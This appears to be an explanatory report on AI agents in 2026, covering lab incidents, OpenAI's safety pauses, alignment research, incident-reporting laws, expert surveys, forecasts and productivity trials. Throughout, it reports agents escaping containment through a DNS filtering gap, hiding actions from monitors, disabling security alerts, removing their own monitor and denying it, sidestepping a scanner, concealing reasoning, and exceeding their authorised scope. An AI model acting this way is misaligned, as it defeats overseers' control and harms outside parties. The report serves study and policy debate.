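A month later, on 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and someone halted the run by hand only about two and a half hours after that. Detection had improved greatly since the spring, when agents used a message board for weeks, but the response had not improved as much.

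Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

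More capable agents can also strengthen defences. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. One, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, would have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had recognised the security risk and the maintainers had not yet published a new release. The agents found the danger quickly, but users were protected only after the maintainers released an update and people installed it.

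OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, so that defences improve along with abilities. This is the best answer to the first premise. But it depends on the defending agents being trustworthy, and a monitor built from the same kind of model as the agent it watches may share its blind spots.

### Lessons that arrive late

The second premise depends on how the time needed to understand a failure well compares with the time between one model and the next. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days apart. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal took about 14 weeks to become public, and OpenAI told the agency concerned a week after launching GPT-6 Astra. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unavailable by the time outside investigators wanted to test its motives.

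Some of the delay was avoidable. OpenAI staff had noticed the first message board about six weeks before the attack, and OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". This weakens the premise if it means that such delays are inevitable. Investigating faster and taking odd behaviour seriously might have closed much of the gap without slowing research.

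Developers have also caught some problems in time. On 7 August, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the top level on its own scale. Tests before release can protect customers, but they come too late to prevent harm that an agent does during training or testing, when the Hugging Face attack and the September escape began.

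### Agents that do AI research

If agents speed up AI research, better agents arrive sooner and speed it up again. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. According to OpenAI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the possibility calls for "extreme caution". Whether the process sustains itself depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Suppose doubling agents' ability takes four months, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 4 × 1.5/2 = 3 months, the one after takes 2.25, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much, the doublings take four, six and nine months, and progress slows even though agents do more and more of the work.

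Bottlenecks matter as well. If agents carry out a share *a* of research *k* times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as ever, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

If agents did 80% of the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if they did that 80% instantly, it would go only five times as fast, because the remaining 20%, such as long training runs, would still take as long as before.

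The best public evidence for a feedback effect is METR's October judgement that AI had probably caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. TasteVal's results on choosing experiments also support it. Neither establishes a self-sustaining loop. Agents could produce a single rise in speed by taking over the easiest work, after which the harder work that remains would limit progress. Evidence for a loop would be a series of doublings, each taking less time than the last, that extra chips and staff could not explain.

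Agents might also speed up safety work, but probably less than they speed up AI development. They can help write a monitor quickly, but observing how people use a system for six months or persuading a legislature still takes about as long as before.

### Progress in alignment

The argument from pace would be much weaker if developers could reliably give agents good aims, because people would then need less outside protection. There has been progress toward this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

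Somebody had already described these failures and could score them. An agent can try hundreds of remedies for a failure with a score, much as it can for a bug with a test. Deciding which research is worth doing is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. Models became much better at many other things over those months, so this skill doesn't seem to improve with general ability.

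Good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, which is quite a different task. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but brought no improvement in separate audits, so the test alone would not have shown a developer which method was better.

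Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in December. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement made to set research priorities, without a measured rate, but the team sees more of Claude's training than outsiders do and has no commercial reason to play down its success. The May experiments are still encouraging because they show that some training carries over, but developers cannot yet reliably predict which training will.

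OpenAI's figures raise a similar difficulty. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test in which a model faces a very hard or impossible task and might go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to the company. That drop is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, but a score of zero doesn't rule out rare failures. Even 100 clean cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and OpenAI launches agents by the tens of thousands.

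Transformer, a publication about AI policy, highlighted more worrying findings in the same model's system card. Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. It is also often aware of being tested, so it may have recognised a scenario based on a famous incident. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, scored below its predecessor both on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its actions, so good behaviour in one model is not guaranteed to carry over to the next.

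### OpenAI's pauses

If competition hurts developers that wait, we would expect them to avoid waiting or to suffer when they do. Anthropic's conduct fits the first half of this prediction. In February 2026, it withdrew its promise to stop training powerful models if their abilities outran its capacity to control them. Its stated reason, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), concerned what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place. OpenAI then chose to wait more than once, contrary to the prediction that companies would avoid doing so.

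| Decision | What it covered | How long it lasted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt after the Hugging Face attack | Leading models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied; OpenAI cleared each kind of work separately | Stronger sandboxes, fewer shared services and standing privileges |
| August slowdown | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | Wider monitoring, more alignment training, strictest security for Astra |
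| September pause | Training and testing of the most capable models, and running them with tools | Announced 25 September, training resumed 1 October | No internet access, newly found flaws fixed, escaped model replaced by a fresh run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | The planned October release of one model | Permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Release of a successor instead |

The attack and Astra's hacking ability led to the August slowdown, although OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune (2026) describes the slowdown as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and says that company policy required a pause at the "critical" level. The policy itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development at that level, whether or not the company plans to release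 the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after its August warning. OpenAI says that by then it had moved Astra work into more strictly isolated environments and added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it. These are substantial changes for a few weeks of engineering. The company said they came at "great cost and delays", and the halt also stopped some of its safety research, which had to move to the new environments too.

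The September pause was broader and shorter. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. Training restarted six days after the announcement. In early October, within a week of the restart, one agent switched off security alerts and another removed its own monitor. These incidents show that fixing one route around oversight left others open, but not that the repairs to the training environment had failed, because both agents were doing internal coding work.

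OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product, is the clearest case of a company giving something up. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. OpenAI had earlier promoted Astra as state of the art in several fields. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives the company credit but argues that a private firm should not be the one to decide. The objection is sound even if one trusts OpenAI's present leaders, because the same company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and a rival with lower standards could have released a similar model without telling anyone.

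The safeguards caused a delay of several weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

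These events disprove the strongest version of the premise, that no company can wait at all, but they are weak evidence about longer pauses. At a doubling time of 131 days, agents' task length grows by about 8% in two weeks and 3% in six days, so OpenAI fell very little behind its rivals. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Rivals who agree to hold back a product risk breaching competition law, whatever their reasons. An antitrust lawsuit followed after Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up.

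### What the laws cover

Laws could spare developers this dilemma by binding all of them at once. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and protects whistleblowers. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law recognises four kinds:

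- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or unauthorised access to them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe

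New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027, so neither covers incidents from 2026. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, at least 17 months before the first audits. If task length keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow at least 15-fold by then. A duty to be audited goes out of date more slowly than a technical test, but the auditors will need methods for auditing agents that don't yet exist.

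The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Once a developer that has signed the code learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

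The table applies these definitions to the main incidents. Regulators might read some of them differently.

| Incident in 2026 | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Probably outside: no injuries, and damage far below the threshold | Probably covered as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| German wiki | Probably outside, unless hiding from monitors raised the risk of catastrophe | Unclear, though the European Commission received a report |
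| Medicare portal | Outside | Unclear: a breach, but of a statistics site outside the EU |
| Cryptocurrency payment | Outside | Probably outside, as the harm was small |
| Users' deleted files | Outside | Usually outside |
| Agent that removed its monitor and denied it | Closest fit, but only if it materially raised the risk of catastrophe | Probably outside, as no serious harm followed |

The American laws are aimed at disasters rather than warnings like the incidents of 2026. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they are more common than crashes and often have the same causes. SB 53 comes closest to this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But those summaries, like the incident reports, go to officials, not the public. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't help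 when the developer takes two months to notice an incident, as OpenAI may have done with the Medicare breach.

Proposals for stronger rules multiplied after the summer. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, notes that members of Congress had stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that AI cannot yet match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of ability brings unplanned behaviour. The guidelines are not yet binding on anyone, including OpenAI.

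### The case against slowing down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that abilities and safeguards are in a race. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and people and organisations adopting those products, and each stage has its own limits on speed. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around them. Adoption is slower still in fields such as medicine, where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators want evidence.

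On this view, a doubling time measured on a test is weak evidence of how fast society must adapt. Anthropic's sample of tool calls supports this view, since software engineering accounted for far more of them than any other field. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition must make companies reckless, because accidents drive away customers and make regulation more likely. They would rather make institutions resilient than restrict who may build powerful models, and they favour familiar controls such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege.

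The incidents of 2026 expose a gap in this argument, because slow adoption protects an organisation only from its own agents. Services Australia had not adopted an OpenAI agent, and Hugging Face had not adopted the ones that broke into its servers. The agents responsible were working in a developer's training and testing systems, where new models run first. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the causes were ordinary: a shared login, exposed credentials and a gap in a filter. OpenAI's remedies were also ordinary and would have been worth having at any pace of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is therefore stronger on employment and institutions than on agents that act against outsiders, where it holds only if developers apply the familiar controls before they need them.

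Another objection is that people learn safety by running systems and seeing what fails. OpenAI describes an internal model, built to work for long periods, that took a series of steps to get around a scanner. Each step looked acceptable alone, and the model wrote that it was avoiding the scanner. The company suspended internal use of the model, turned such incidents into tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Probably nobody would have designed those safeguards well without first seeing the behaviour. A long pause in 2025 would have delayed its discovery, and the first failure might then have come from a more capable agent in wider use.

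This is a strong reason to deploy agents gradually while their mistakes are small. But it assumes that someone notices the small failures and acts on them before a large one. The message board of May 2026 was an early and fairly harmless failure, and OpenAI learned its lesson only after the attack in July. The argument also works better for mistakes that users can see than for those that affect people who don't know an agent was involved.

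A pause by one company or country may achieve little if others continue, a problem economists call leakage. If two companies are level and one stops for six months, its rival's agents will by then manage tasks 2.6 times as long at the recent rate of progress, and the world's most advanced agents will arrive just as soon. The company that stopped may have been the more careful one, and it loses influence over customers and standards. It may also rush to catch up afterwards, using chips and ideas it accumulated during the break. A national pause has the same weakness on a larger scale and would also delay useful products.

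Leakage is a serious objection to a pause meant to slow the whole field, but it hardly affects a pause meant to repair something. When OpenAI stopped work to cut its agents off from the internet, outsiders became safer from those agents whatever its competitors did. Slowing the field would take an agreement, and OpenAI says it will press for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Governments would need a way to check what companies in other countries were training, because they cannot learn this from the models on sale.

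## What researchers and the public say in surveys and forecasts

Governments are more likely to seek such an agreement if experts and voters think one is needed. Surveys can show how many people are worried about a risk, but they are weak evidence of its size. If a thousand people base their opinions on the same alarming article, their answers provide little more evidence than one person's would. Forecasts of agents' abilities are easier to judge, because the dates some of them were made for have already passed.

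### The harms that specialists and researchers expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 kinds of harm. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. For each risk in their own field, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something such as democracy.

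The specialists estimated the probability of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. Their average estimates were 21.5% from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and hacking, about 17% from AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, and 16.6% from competition between developers or states. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, which each specialist had to imagine, the averages fell to 12%, 9% and 7%.

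A loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that subject experts often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy. The 95% interval for the highest figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average depends on who was on the panel.

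A broader group of researchers had more ordinary worries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", they most often named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, and 1.9% named a lack of human oversight. Agent use rose sharply only in 2025, so these answers are weak evidence of what researchers now think about agents.

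O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that risk gets. But the figure depends on how they sorted the answers, because they counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these come to as much as 10.4%, almost level with malicious use. The question also allowed only one worry, so it didn't measure people's other worries. Someone who sees a 5% chance of human extinction may still name job losses, because those seem much more likely.

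### The 44% figure from Canada

At a 2025 forum on AI in finance, 44% of those polled picked autonomous AI as a source of systemic risk, meaning risk to the financial system as a whole. The figure comes from *FIFAI II*, a report by Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). The report covers a workshop that OSFI ran on 29 October 2025 with the finance ministry, the central bank and the Global Risk Institute.

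Just over 50 people attended, including bankers, regulators and academics, and each could choose two answers from a list of "significant contributors to systemic risk". Autonomous AI came first with 44%, or about 22 people if nearly everyone voted, ahead of dependence on a few outside suppliers (32%) and feedback loops between AI systems (30%). The report's text calls the top answer the "primary source" of risk today, which is stronger than the poll's heading. A person who ranked autonomous AI second would still have counted towards the 44%.

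Participants explained their votes by comparing an agent to a rogue trader. The report also describes how agents that manage companies' cash could make bank deposits less stable by reacting quickly to news and rumours. This would be an externality, since each agent might be serving its own company well. The same participants often said that "the biggest risk is not doing enough" with AI.

### How the question and the sample change the answer

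The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the US public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a round from May and June 2026, in which respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

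Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

This is lower than the 21.5% that the Delphi panel gave for dangerous capabilities alone, even though the Delphi threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The Delphi figure is an average, so a few very worried panelists can raise it, and the panel's definition also included harms to rights and democracy. Even so, expert panels can give very different answers to similar questions.

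The table compares these results with two others. In a 2023 survey, AI authors estimated the probability of future AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from the audience at an event at Harvard.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answer |
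|---|---|---|---|
| Risk specialists (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Panel of experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, from any AI | 2031 | About 16% (from medians) |
| Panel of experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) |
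| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | About 50% (median) |

The gap between the last two rows is probably due largely to who chose to attend. AI had also advanced in the two years between the surveys, and the Harvard version added a word to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%, so a headline could use either figure.

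O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey, by asking researchers for probabilities, treats them as prophets and hides their uncertainty. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested that the survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that 15% of the people it contacted responded, compared with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started their survey. They invited 99,516 people and used 4,260 replies, which is 4.3%.

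A large sample does not fix this. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. If the true share among the people who did not reply were 20%, the figure for everyone invited would be

0.043 × 9% + 0.957 × 20% ≈ 19.5%

Nobody knows what the missing people think, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 9%.

Financial interest seems to affect answers too, though not always by much. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. Almost none of them named the environment as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations. But 43% of industry researchers said AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work, close to the 47% in universities. The survey cannot show how much of the difference comes from researchers'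 salaries and how much from less worried people being more willing to join a company. People who study AI risk for a living also have a stake, since their funding depends on others taking the risk seriously.

### Whether development is too fast

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 1.6% of researchers named speed as their greatest worry, while 1.0% worried that progress might stall. The rest may still be uneasy about the pace, because many of the more common worries, such as misuse and job losses, could get worse if AI develops faster. Researchers who thought human-level general AI was inevitable were much more likely to agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible".

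O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Given a choice, 77% preferred to design systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23% preferred to pursue general AI directly. Hardly anyone would want an unacceptable risk-benefit profile, so the result is weak evidence of support for caution. A question that included a specific drawback of caution, such as a two-year delay in new medicines, would be a better test.

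The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to consider scenarios with different rates of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. However, the rapid scenario also includes far more capable AI in 2030, able to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, so the fivefold difference reflects both the speed of progress and the capability of the AI.

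### Benefits against harms

Researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks. In a 2023 survey of the UK public by the Office for National Statistics, 57% thought so, and 28% thought the risks were greater. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, saw no way for AI to have a positive impact on people's lives.

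The two groups agreed more about harms. Both put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of a list of possible harms. The public's next concern was worse customer service.

Experts were still more optimistic about AI than the public in 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May that asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years. In that round, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public predicted a positive impact. More experts (58.3%) than members of the public (36.9%) thought AI would make people better at making difficult decisions, but about two-thirds of both groups expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

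The institute's public panel gave much lower odds of a major harm event than its experts did, so the public's pessimism does not seem to come from expecting a disaster. Experts may be more optimistic because they expect larger benefits rather than less harm.

A single question about whether AI's benefits will outweigh its risks does not identify people who expect a lot of both. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which classed 40.9% of the scientists as seeing high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also saw both as high. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a round from June and July 2026 in which the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress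 was rapid, and 1.65 million if it was slow. The experts had also given higher odds of catastrophe if progress was rapid. They expected life satisfaction to stay about the same either way.

### Forecasts of what agents can do

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best agent measured at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. A month later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecasts felt "much too conservative" and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

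The 12-hour estimate was still only half her forecast and very uncertain. The results on individual tasks were better evidence, as Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. The working week (40 hours) reported for leading agents in November matches the top of her January range but is well short of 100 hours. Even allowing for METR's change of tasks, her first forecast was probably too low and her correction may have been too high.

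Larger panels have also guessed low. In the survey round that began on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run trend but is slower than the recent one. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

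In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would reach 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's questions, years earlier than predicted. That is a large forecasting error, though the test's questions change and later sets may be harder.

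Forecasters who expect rapid progress have done better on tests, though they have sometimes guessed too high. Epoch AI checked the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Half of these people expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
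| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. All the models Epoch AI had tested on it had together solved only 87% of the problems, so to reach the forecast, a single model would have had to do better than all of them combined. They also expected much more public concern than there was. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were more optimistic about AI's progress than most people.

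Forecasts of larger milestones are harder to check because the predicted dates keep changing. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave a substantial chance that by 2027 a company would have an AI able to do any coding task its best engineer could do, faster and more cheaply, but lowered that chance in May 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a related milestone, when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work, then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

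Posts on Redwood Research's blog changed direction in a similar way. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028, because the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible for 2025 had not happened. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised expectations after several new models did better than expected. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but swings of a year or more within months show that no one should rely much on a particular date.

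Predicting test scores well does not show that someone can predict harm. The survey that Epoch AI checked included questions about danger, but OpenAI's own risk ratings determined the correct answers. Forecasters gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for model autonomy from low to medium, and only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to high. OpenAI did both. Nobody could score the forecast about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework during the year.

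## The benefits of agents and how risks are weighed against them

Deciding how much freedom to give an agent requires estimating the benefits as well as the harms, because a larger benefit can justify a larger risk. Most measurements of the benefits come from programming, which leaves detailed records. Many of these measurements cover AI tools in general, so they do not separate the benefits of agents from those of chatbots and programs that only finish a line of code.

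### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) it accepted per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

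The average active developer's output did double, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, though it took ten months. He and his colleagues then compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers over the same months. On this measure, AI raised output about 1.5-fold on average. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the increase came with continued use. The company's remaining growth occurred among users and non-users alike, so it may or may not have come from AI. The tools were also not assigned at random, and some developers may have used AI heavily because they already had a lot to finish.

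A target like this can tempt developers to cheat, for example by splitting one change into three. There is little sign that they did, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But conditions were favourable, as developers had unlimited access to AI tools and much of the code was new. In projects begun before 2022, the gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request by the end.

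The reviewers bore another part of the cost. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose by a factor of about

3.1 × 32/11 ≈ 9

Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing that people no longer did, and covered 84% of pull requests by the end. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence against gradual damage, because faults that developers haven't noticed don't lead to reversals.

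Handing code reviews to AI may not ease the burden on people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that it solves the problem of growing review volume. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the share of changes reviewed by people was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted its figures by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it.

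### Developers who felt faster than they were

A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when keen developers choose to use AI tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list 246 tasks from projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when it was. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

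On a two-hour task at the trial's pay of $150 an hour, such a developer would think AI had saved $60 when it had cost $57. The slowdown is out of date, as the trial used tools from early 2025 on large, demanding projects. The misjudgement still matters because most studies of time saved rely on people's own estimates.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers needed 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR's *Progress Report* describes this as evidence of "material acceleration", but both intervals include the possibility of no change.

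The true gain was probably larger than these numbers. Many developers would no longer work without AI, so some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. These omissions also make the trial's results hard to use. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made recruiting harder.

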